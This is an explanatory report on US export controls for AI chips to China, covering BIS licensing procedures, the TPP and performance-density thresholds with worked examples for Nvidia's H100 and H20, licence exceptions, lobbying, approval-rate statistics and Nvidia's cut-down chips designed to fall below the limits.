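# Licences, exemptions and substitute chips under US semiconductor export controls

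## What the controls restrict and how a chip is measured against them

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most capable AI chips (the processors that train and run AI models) and many of the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides who gets a licence. Chip designers, especially the American firm Nvidia, have responded by applying for licences and exemptions and designing weaker chips that fall below the legal limits. Chinese buyers have bought those chips, and have also used Chinese-made ones and rented computing power abroad. Much of the dispute over whether Washington should allow all this depends on what the rules cover and how BIS measures a chip.

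The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the President to regulate exports to protect national security and support foreign policy. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in May 2026 that he must do so mainly through the Commerce Department. BIS implements the controls through the Export Administration Regulations, which deal largely with "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. The regulations apply to shipments out of the United States, later shipments of the same goods between foreign countries, and handovers within a foreign country. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Some rules apply to people's activities, so an American engineer may need a licence to help a Chinese factory make advanced chips even if no American product changes hands.

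### What the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its purposes in the preamble to the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems for jamming and signals intelligence, and design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also wrote that China was using AI to track its own citizens. A separate part of the preamble concerned China's chip factories, because BIS thought it contrary to American interests for China to be able to make such chips at home. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) put more weight on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Officials feared that these models would help with weapons design, battlefield planning and cyber attacks, and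 wanted to restrict any chip useful for training them.

The licence requirement for AI chips covers every buyer in China, not only military ones. BIS's reason in 2022 was that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in weapons programmes. So controls that depend on the exporter knowing the end use are much less effective there.

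These aims can conflict, and the government has another, which is to preserve American leadership in technology. The 2018 Act treats that leadership as part of national security, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in 2023 that it had tried not to undercut it or to interfere unduly with trade. The agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the United States as committed to spreading its technology around the world while keeping the sensitive parts from misuse. (American officials had by then started to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where others write AI.) Withholding chips slows Chinese AI developers today, but it also leaves Chinese chip makers with less competition at home. Selling the chips helps the developers and exposes the chip makers to more competition.

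Commenting on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign goods, including Chinese ones, would replace restricted American products. BIS answered that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that disadvantage American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that some people want looser controls so that Chinese firms stay dependent on American suppliers, while others reply that American sales would fill gaps that China cannot yet fill itself. It also notes that China adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, well before any of these rules. That makes the first position harder to assess, because some of China's drive for self-reliance would exist anyway. People's views on any particular sale probably depend a good deal on how they rank the aims of the controls.

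### Needing a licence and getting one

Under the controls, a licence requirement determines whether an exporter has to apply for a licence, and a separate review policy determines how officials decide on the application. That policy can range from near-certain refusal to near-certain approval. News reports often blur this distinction by describing the controls as a ban, or a change to them as lifting a ban.

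The 2022 rule required a licence for AI chips bound for China and set a presumption of denial for most applications, meaning that BIS refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve. It made an exception for chip-making goods going to factories in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries. Officials reviewed those applications case by case, starting with no presumption and considering factors such as the level of the technology and the factory's customers.

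In 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries because it feared that chips would pass through them to China. It set a presumption of approval for most buyers in those countries, whereas a data centre in Shanghai seeking a licence for the same chip would probably be refused.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but exporters still need a licence.

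### Goods, names and foreign factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assigns a code to each type of sensitive item on its Commerce Control List. AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods rather than software or know-how. Computers that contain such chips fall under 4A090. Some products, such as encryption equipment, already had older codes. In 2023 BIS added a paragraph "z" to nine of those codes for items that also reach the limits for AI chips or the computers containing them. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and supplies it with data.

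The Entity List restricts exports to named foreign organisations. BIS adds an organisation after judging that it is involved, or may become involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Exporters then need a licence to send it controlled goods and often many ordinary ones. The best-known entry is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company that also designs AI chips. Because the list works by name, a company can move a business outside it by restructuring. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium with Chinese government ties. BIS never listed Honor, so Honor could resume working with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2025 BIS issued a rule that also covered affiliates of certain listed organisations, but that November it suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, with the option to extend the suspension (Bureau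 of Industry and Security, 2025).

Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan and South Korea, but the foreign direct product rule brings many of them under US export controls. The rule applies to a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as nearly every advanced chip factory does. BIS expanded the rule in 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for Huawei. In 2022 it added two new versions, for advanced computing and for supercomputers, and widened a third that covered 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. A factory in Taiwan may therefore need an American licence to ship chips to China, even if a Chinese firm designed them.

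In May 2025 BIS concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of the controls, and it warned that anyone who used them risked breaking US law. Under the separate Foundry Due Diligence Rule, factories that may not know a chip's speed must presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in the top tier of 3A090 and are meant for data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A factory can rebut this presumption only in set ways, which BIS narrowed in November 2026.

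### The limits of 2022 and 2023

Under the original test, a chip was controlled only if it met two thresholds. It had to be able to exchange data with other chips, excluding memory, at a rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s), counting traffic in both directions. Its computing speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, also had to reach 4,800. Including the data rate made some sense because developers train large models on many chips that must keep exchanging results.

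A designer could avoid the controls by slowing only a chip's link to other chips, without reducing its computing speed. Nvidia soon offered China cut-down chips with the link at 400 GB/s. In 2023, BIS concluded that some chips outside the controls were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones, and it replaced link speed in the test with two other quantities.

Total processing performance, or TPP, is the old speed measure with a tighter definition:

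TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second a chip can, at its peak, multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. This step makes up most of a neural network's computation. Chip makers conventionally count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, and their data sheets normally include the doubling already. So for most purposes TPP is the data-sheet speed times the bit length.

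The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying the speed by the bit length puts the different speeds on one scale. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both have a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's modes give different TPPs, the highest counts, and if it has several processing units, their TPPs are added together.

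Performance density relates that speed to size:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The "applicable" area includes only logic silicon made with newer processes that use non-planar transistors, which stand up from the chip's surface instead of lying flat. Without that restriction, a designer could presumably have lowered the density by adding cheap silicon made with an older process.

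With these two numbers BIS drew the following limits:

| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | any |
| Top tier (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower tier (3A090.b) | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower tier (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip that fits any one row is controlled. The 2023 rule let exporters send lower-tier chips to China under a licence exception if they first notified BIS and it did not object, but it required a licence for top-tier data-centre chips. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, fall outside 3A090 unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

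The density rows are needed because, with a limit on TPP alone, a Chinese firm could have bought a larger number of smaller chips and ended up with the same total. A density limit can cover those smaller chips too, because a small chip made with the latest technology still has high performance per square millimetre.

A data-centre chip can be large and modern and still avoid the controls if it is slow for its size. For example, a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 is uncontrolled if its density is below 3.2, which requires about 750 square millimetres or more of modern silicon, close to the size of Nvidia's largest chips. Neither formula includes memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, so a designer could keep that high.

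### Nvidia's H100 as a worked example

Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022, and for some time it was the standard chip for training large AI models. By Nvidia's specifications the fastest version performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure already counts each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so the only thing left to do is multiply by the bit length:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

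The H100's 16-bit mode runs at half the speed of its 8-bit mode on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same. That TPP is about 3.3 times the top-tier limit of 4,800, which is enough on its own to require a licence.

The chip's area is 814 square millimetres, all of it modern logic silicon. Hence:

15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

The H100's performance density is also about 3.3 times the relevant limit of 5.92. The two ratios match largely because the density limit is roughly the TPP limit divided by the H100's area. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 811 square millimetres would have a density of 5.92. The H100 would also fail the 2022 test, since its link to other chips runs at 900 GB/s and its TPP is far above 4,800.

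If Nvidia cut the design into five equal parts and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of about 3,170. That is below 4,800, but BIS would still put the parts in the top tier because their density would remain 19.4. Nvidia would have to cut the design into at least ten parts, each with a TPP of about 1,580, for them to fall below the 1,600 floor and outside the controls.

A TPP calculated from a data sheet will be too high if it uses the chip's "sparse" speed. Many AI chips can skip some multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero, in a pattern the hardware supports, and manufacturers often advertise the speed under that condition. Both the 2022 and the 2023 rule specify the "dense" speed, measured without this shortcut. The H100's advertised sparse speed is about 3,958 trillion operations a second, exactly double its dense speed, and would give a TPP of nearly 31,700.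 Doubling the dense speed for the 2 in the formula produces the same wrong answer, because the data sheet figure already includes that factor. Neither mistake changes the outcome for the H100, but either could make a legal chip near a limit look illegal.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The outgoing Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would have extended chip licensing worldwide and divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners were exempt. Most other countries could get chips through approved data centres and under caps on total computing power, while China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule also restricted exports of model weights, the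 numbers that make up a trained AI model, for the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

The rule's main provisions were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) reports that two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The department did not formally rescind it for another eighteen months. Until then the text remained in the regulations, and companies could not be sure about the parts that only restated older requirements.

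One such doubt was whether the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it did, wherever the subsidiaries were. When the rescission came, it was partial. BIS kept one licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, according to Morrison Foerster.

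| Date | Rule or decision |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips for China (link speed plus computing speed) and on advanced chip-making tools |
| October 2023 | New limits based on TPP and performance density; licence requirement for dozens more countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making tools; new foreign direct product rules |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing in three groups of countries |
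| January 2025 | Foundry Due Diligence Rule, with the presumption that certain advanced chips belong in the top tier |
| May 2025 | Announcement that BIS will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the rule on affiliates of Entity List organisations |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review in place of a presumption of denial for certain chips to China, including the H200 |
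| May 2026 | Guidance that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad |
| November 2026 | Formal rescission of most of the AI Diffusion Rule; new licence requirement for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies large-scale remote access |

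## How firms apply for licences and exemptions

A firm that wants to sell a chip abroad first has to work out which code on the Commerce Control List applies to the chip. BIS lets firms classify their own products, and most do. For an AI chip, the firm calculates the total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, then judges whether it designed or markets the chip for data centres. That judgement is more open to dispute than the calculations, because the same silicon can often go into either a gaming computer or a server. If the firm picks the wrong code and ships without a licence it needed, BIS can fine it even for an honest mistake.

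A firm that wants more certainty can request a formal classification through SNAP-R, BIS's online filing system. It submits the technical specifications and proposes a code, and the regulations give BIS 14 days to reply. The reply covers only the product, so the firm may still need a licence because of who the buyer is or how the buyer plans to use it.

A firm that is unsure what a rule means can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, which BIS is supposed to issue within 30 days. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in one such opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Data centres could therefore rent computing to customers in places where shipping the chips would have required a licence. BIS narrowed that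 position in November 2026.

BIS also publishes guidance on its own initiative, which can cause problems for firms that had read a rule differently. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published in May, covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS presented it as a clarification of a requirement dating from 17 November 2023, so any unlicensed sale since then had been a violation. At a House hearing in July 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga asked why the guidance let Chinese companies keep advanced Nvidia chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, replied that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves, according to The Standard (2026).

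Chip factories have a harder job because they have to classify other companies' designs. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule presumed that a chip was controlled, and one way to rebut that presumption was to count transistors. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the finished chip could escape the presumption if it had no high-bandwidth memory and fewer than 35 billion transistors, for exports completed in 2027, with the limit rising to 40 billion from 2029. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion. A chip designer could also apply to BIS for approval of the company, rather than of a particular sale, by joining a list of approved designers, and packaging companies had a similar list (Miller & Chevalier, 2026).

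### The licence application

An exporter that needs a licence applies through SNAP-R too. It must name the buyer, the final user and any intermediaries, and give the product's code, specifications, quantity, value and intended use. For many goods worth more than $50,000, the Chinese buyer must also obtain an end-user statement from China's commerce ministry, so the Chinese government can delay a sale before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has seen it. Since January 2026, BIS's revised review policy has set extra requirements for applications covering Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, including an independent laboratory test, checks on the customer and a list of remote users.

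Applying is free because federal law bars BIS from charging for considering or issuing a licence. The Congressional Research Service notes this in its discussion of chip sales from which the government was to receive a share of the proceeds.

BIS does not decide alone. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review any application, and each can recommend approval, approval with conditions or denial. An executive order of 1995 and the export regulations set a timetable for settling disagreements among them:

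| Stage | Who acts | Days allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS | 9 |
| Agency review | State, Defense and Energy | 30 |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, an official from Commerce, decides after hearing the agencies | 14 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet members, by majority vote | 5 to appeal, 11 to decide |
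| President | An agency may appeal to the President | 5 to appeal |

The government has 90 days across all stages to decide a case or refer it to the President, who has no deadline. An agency that misses its 30-day deadline counts as having no objection. Most cases never reach the committees, because the agencies agree or compromise on conditions.

Commerce has the advantage in the Operating Committee because its own official makes the decision for most goods. On appeal, the higher bodies vote, so the other departments can outvote Commerce. A Defense official who dislikes a sale can therefore force a decision by more senior people, which presumably makes Commerce more willing to accept conditions early on.

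The timetable protects the agencies from one another more than it protects the applicant. The clock stops while BIS waits for more information, checks the buyer in person or seeks assurances from a foreign government. If officials take too long, the exporter does not receive a licence by default. The exporter also has little recourse in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the law under which American courts usually review agencies' actions.

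An approval usually lasts four years and often carries conditions, such as a ban on resale or a duty to report deliveries. If BIS intends to deny an application, it tells the applicant why and allows 20 days for a response. It can also return an application without action, for example because the firm did not need a licence, left out information or asked to withdraw. A return is not formally a denial, but a firm that withdraws after learning that officials oppose its application still has no licence.

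### Exporting without an individual licence

An exporter does not have to go through this process if the sale meets the regulations' conditions for a licence exception. The main exception for AI chips going to China is Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which was introduced in 2023 and requires advance notice. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) linked NAC to chips just below the strictest limits, but it also covers top-tier chips not meant for data centres.

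For example, Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022, performs about 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second without the sparse shortcut, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285. That exceeds the limit of 4,800, so exporting it to China requires a licence. But because Nvidia did not design or market the card for data centres, an exporter could try to use licence exception NAC instead.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* requires the exporter to notify the bureau (BIS) at least 25 days before shipping. The exporter must also supply the chip's total processing performance, its performance density, and a data sheet or similar document that shows how the maker designed and marketed it. At any point in the 25 days, BIS can respond that the sale needs a licence. Otherwise, on the twenty-fifth day, BIS uses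 its tracking system either to issue a confirmation number, which the exporter enters in its shipping declaration, or to tell the exporter to apply for a licence.

Notification takes much less than 90 days and involves far less paperwork. One notification can also cover repeated shipments of the same chip to the same customer, up to a stated quantity and value. The exporter may base those figures on estimated future sales but still needs a purchase order before each shipment. The waiting period pauses if Congress fails to fund the government, which is a risk for anyone with a delivery date. The shutdown in the autumn of 2025 lasted 43 days.

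NAC does not override restrictions on particular buyers, so an exporter cannot use it to supply a company on the Entity List. BIS has less control over the chips after they arrive. In April 2024 it split the exception in two, according to a notice to exporters titled *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)*. The second part, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), requires no notice. It mostly covers sales to other countries for which AI chips need a licence, but it also covers transfers within China. A Chinese company that received chips under NAC could therefore pass them to another Chinese company without telling BIS, as long as the new owner and its plans for the chips did not trigger a separate licence requirement.

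Chip makers have their own licence exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM). An AI chip may cross several borders before anyone can use it, for example from a factory in Taiwan to a packaging plant in Malaysia and then to a warehouse elsewhere. ACM lets companies outside China move controlled chips for development, production and storage without applying for a licence at every step. BIS introduced it in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and, according to ArentFox Schiff, narrowed it almost immediately in the Foundry Due Diligence Rule.

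Other exceptions and exemptions concern factories more than chips. Squire Patton Boggs describe one from December 2024 that permits limited exports to less advanced chip factories. Foreign facilities that BIS has approved by name, called validated end users, can receive listed goods without a licence for each shipment.

### What survived the November 2026 rule

The rule of November 2026 kept ACM but removed several other exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, lists three routes that disappeared:

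- Artificial Intelligence Authorization, for sales to companies from close allies
- Low Processing Performance, for small amounts of computing power
- the scheme for approving foreign data centres as validated end users

The AI Diffusion Rule had introduced the first two as ways to avoid a worldwide licence requirement that BIS never enforced, so removing them probably made little difference to exporters. BIS had created the data-centre scheme slightly earlier, in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule only changed it. NAC and ACA are not among the removals Gayed lists, so both seem to remain in force.

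Keeping the ACM exception matters more than it would have a month earlier, because BIS used the same rule to start requiring licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Malaysia is one of the world's main centres for packaging and testing chips, and without the exception every batch sent there might have needed a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also created a new exemption for those five countries. Under its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need no licence to supply companies there that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, provided that they file reports. An American cloud company building in Singapore can therefore get chips on easier terms than a Singaporean rival. The first monthly reporting cycle starts on 1 December 2026, according to Gayed.

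New restrictions can also affect shipments and contracts already under way, and BIS has two main ways of softening this. The first is a savings clause, which lets goods already in transit complete their journey under the old rules. The clause in the January 2025 chip rule applied to goods already aboard a carrier (JD Supra, 2025), and the November 2026 rule has a conditional version lasting 30 days (Morrison Foerster). The second is to give firms time to obtain a licence. Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain one if they want to continue, or they may face restrictions on future exports.

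A temporary general licence permits a defined kind of transaction until a set date for anyone who meets its terms, without an application. BIS issued one in May 2019 to allow some dealings with Huawei to continue after it put the company on the Entity List, and it kept extending that licence until August 2020. Another came with the chip controls of October 2022. It allowed companies from the United States and friendly countries to keep assembling and testing controlled goods in China for customers elsewhere until April 2023. The 2023 rules added more, which BIS set to expire at the end of 2025. These licences give firms time to move their supply chains, but firms that expect an extension have less reason to move quickly.

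### Letters to individual firms

BIS can restrict a sale without publishing a rule. Several parts of the export regulations allow it to tell a company directly that particular exports need a licence because someone might misuse or divert them. Export lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter, after the wording of the regulations. It takes effect as soon as the company receives it.

On 26 August 2022, six weeks before the first chip controls, the US government privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The October rule applied similar limits to all companies. In April 2025, the government again privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence, this time to sell the H20, a chip Nvidia had modified for China. The public learned of both requirements because Nvidia, as a publicly traded company, had to disclose them in securities filings, whereas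 a private company might never have mentioned them.

The next month BIS wrote to firms that make chip-design software, telling them they would need a licence for sales to China, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS withdrew the requirement in July, about six weeks later, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms.

Letters suit a government that needs to move quickly. If BIS had announced the 2022 controls in advance, Chinese buyers could have stocked up. The drawback, as the software episode shows, is that officials can drop a restriction as easily as they impose it. The companies had no public text to study and no chance to comment. They could not easily tell whether BIS was worried about their software or the government wanted something to trade for magnets.

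### Changing the rules

Firms can also try to change the rules. The formal way is to submit comments, but BIS usually issues its chip controls as interim final rules, which take effect before the comment period ends. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American chip makers' association, submitted its *SIA Comments to BIS on Advanced Computing IFR* (2024) on 17 January 2024, two months after the rule took effect. Comments on the November 2026 rule are due by 19 January 2027, also two months after it took effect.

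Comments mostly influence the next rule. They can still be worthwhile, because BIS has revised its chip controls almost every year and often responds to earlier comments when it does. Many useful comments are technical. Morrison Foerster, for example, suggests that companies comment on how the November rule adds up computing power across linked data centres. A company can protect commercial secrets by filing a full version for officials and a public version with the secrets removed, so the public file may omit the figures that most influenced officials.

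Trade associations let competitors share the cost of this work and criticise a rule without any one of them standing out. But their positions tend to be compromises, because a designer of AI chips, a maker of factory equipment and a company with plants in China want somewhat different things.

Firms also lobby the government while applying for licences and exemptions. Companies that employ lobbyists must file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, giving their total lobbying spending, the issues they raised and the parts of government they contacted. Nvidia reported $640,000 for 2024 and several times that for 2025. The reports do not show how much was spent on export controls, and the totals are tiny compared with Nvidia's revenue, which by Gayed's figures was about $216 billion in its 2026 financial year. Reported spending is a poor guide to influence, particularly for a company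 whose chief executive could meet the president.

In August 2025 BIS approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. The Congressional Research Service cites a *Financial Times* report that the licences came after Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump. The timing suggests that the meeting helped but does not prove it, because the US was also negotiating with China over trade that summer and BIS approved a similar chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

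Both explanations have the decision coming from above the licensing officials, and there are other signs of this. In a press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its November 2026 rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Standard carried a Reuters report that Commerce had held off adding more than 100 companies to the Entity List because the administration wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A large firm may do better to argue its case to the White House or the Treasury than to perfect an application to BIS, but smaller exporters mostly do not have that choice.

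### Backlogs and budgets

Most of what the public knows about licensing comes from occasional BIS figures, leaks and hearings. In the 2023 financial year BIS handled 37,943 applications for all countries, denied 2 per cent and took an average of 38 days to process them, according to an August 2025 Reuters report. By the time of that report, thousands of applications were stalled, including many for China, and one American official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades. Reuters attributed it to turmoil at the agency, which had lost experienced staff.

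The Government Accountability Office reviewed the chip controls in December 2024 and found that companies had struggled to understand and comply with them. BIS had responded with guidance, outreach and amendments. This work takes up the time of technical specialists BIS also needs to judge applications.

At the House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing on 14 July 2026, Kessler asked Congress for an extra $215 million, which would nearly double the BIS budget, to $450 million (Legis1, 2026). He called his enforcement unit "overburdened" and said the money would let him hire more than 300 enforcement officers. The extra officers might catch more smugglers, but they would not necessarily shorten the queue for licences, and more inspections could even give licensing staff more questions to answer.

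Members of both parties doubted that money was the main problem. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that BIS had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade, and accused Trump of turning export controls into a bargaining chip. Kessler replied that enforcing the existing list was important. Both could be right. A staff shortage could explain slow licensing, but it does not explain why BIS went nine months without adding companies to the list, especially if officials had already picked them out.

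### What approval rates leave out

Figures for China alone usually show high approval rates. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2022 that BIS had approved 2,652 applications to export technology to China in 2020, or 94 per cent of the total. Figures obtained earlier by Reuters covered two companies on the Entity List, Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip maker. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's. Critics of BIS took such numbers as evidence that the controls restricted hardly anything.

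Approval rates are weaker evidence of how permissive BIS is than they seem, because firms rarely file applications they expect to lose. Preparing an application takes time and money, and a refusal can make the firm look bad to competitors and customers if it leaks. Suppose 100 firms would like to sell a chip to China, 80 of them expect a denial and do not apply, and BIS approves 18 of the other 20. The approval rate is 90 per cent, but only 18 per cent of the firms that wanted to sell can do so. If BIS then became stricter and the weaker applicants also stopped applying, the approval rate could rise.

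Approval rates from before and after 2022 are especially unreliable to compare. Many exporters of AI chips would not have bothered to apply under a presumption of denial. A change to case-by-case review invites applications that firms had been holding back, so the approval rate could fall even as the policy became more generous.

The way BIS counts applications is another problem. The *Journal*'s 94 per cent figure left out applications that BIS returned without action, some of which were in effect refusals. A rate based on the number of applications also counts a shipment of spare parts the same as a billion-dollar order of chips, and it does not show whether conditions were strict enough to put off the buyer.

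Approved sales may not go ahead. By the July 2026 hearing, BIS had approved licences for about $10 billion of H200 sales, Legis1 reported, but Kessler said very few of the chips had been shipped. Judging the policy by the value of approvals would therefore have greatly overestimated how much computing power China had gained from it.

Better data exist, but most are not public. The Export Control Reform Act keeps licence applications confidential to protect the exporters' business. A law passed in August 2025 requires Commerce to report to Congress each year on applications to supply listed companies in China and certain other countries. Kessler told the committee that his department had also provided a list of H200 applications and their status, but that list is confidential.

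## How chips are redesigned to stay below the limits

Several properties determine how well a chip runs AI, and an export limit covers only some of them. A designer who wants to sell in China without a licence lowers the restricted property and keeps or even improves the others. This rarely requires a new chip, which would take years to design, because the designer can permanently switch off part of an existing one in months.

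### The A800 and H800

The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it reached the limits on both computing speed and data exchange with other chips, the second of which was 600 GB/s. Nvidia's A100, its leading AI chip before the H100, has a TPP of 4,992, and its NVLink connection to other chips runs at exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia slowed the connection to 400 GB/s and sold the resulting chip in China as the A800. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reported that the other main specifications had hardly changed. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a guide for server buyers, supports this, listing 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second and 80 GB of memory, the same as the A100.

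TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new cut-down A800 GPU created because of US export controls* reports that Nvidia told Reuters the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter of 2022, before BIS released the rule on 7 October. The government's private letter of 26 August probably explains how Nvidia could start so early. Nvidia's securities filing at the time described the letter as covering future chips that matched the A100 in both peak speed and chip-to-chip data rate, so Nvidia already knew that lowering either one would be enough.

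The 2022 rule counted all of a chip's connections, except those to memory, toward its 600 GB/s limit. The A800's ordinary connection to its server added 64 GB/s to the chip's 400 GB/s, for a total of 464 GB/s. This left Nvidia less room for a faster chip than the 400 GB/s figure suggests. HotHardware wondered whether Nvidia had chosen that figure to leave room for a 500 GB/s chip the next year. The rule also covered chips that someone could reprogram to reach 600 GB/s, so Nvidia could not have complied by using a software lock that the buyer could remove.

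The H800 applied the same idea to the H100. The Congressional Research Service says both Chinese versions had their links cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. That is right for the A800, and Nvidia's data sheet for a 40 GB version also lists 400 GB/s. For the H800, it is right only for the plug-in card. Nvidia also sold the H100 as a module with a 900 GB/s link, which was what developers mostly used for training large models, and the Chinese version of that module lost more than half its link speed.

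Nvidia made one other cut, to the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers. Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA H800 PCIe Gen5 GPU* lists 0.8 trillion 64-bit operations a second for the card, against about 26 trillion for the equivalent H100. Scientists need 64-bit numbers for simulations, including those of nuclear weapons, but AI developers hardly use them. Nvidia may have made the cut because of the separate controls on supercomputers, which count 64-bit speed. The card's speed on the shorter numbers that AI uses did not change. It remained at 1,513 trillion 8-bit operations a second without the sparse shortcut, which gives a TPP of 12,104, about two and a half times the limit.

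The A800 was sold legally in China for about a year. The H800, which followed in March 2023, was sold legally for only about seven months, but the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for a well-known language model. In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test, so the A800 and H800 were restricted like the chips they were based on. Lenovo had stopped selling the H800 by the end of that month. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* noted that the new limits also covered chips Nvidia had not designed for China, including the L40S, a server chip, and the RTX 4090 gaming card.

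### The H20, L20 and L2

Nvidia now had to cut the computing speed itself. By November 2023, within weeks of the new rule, details of three chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, had leaked.

The H20 is a weakened H100. It performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is:

296 × 8 = 2,368

Its silicon is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is:

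2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 is well below the top tier but much closer to the lower one. One part of the lower tier begins at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 is below that by 32, or 1.3 per cent. The other part covers any chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of at least 3.2, which excludes the H20 because its large area keeps its density below 3.2. If Nvidia had put the same computing speed on less than 740 square millimetres of silicon, the chip would have needed a licence.

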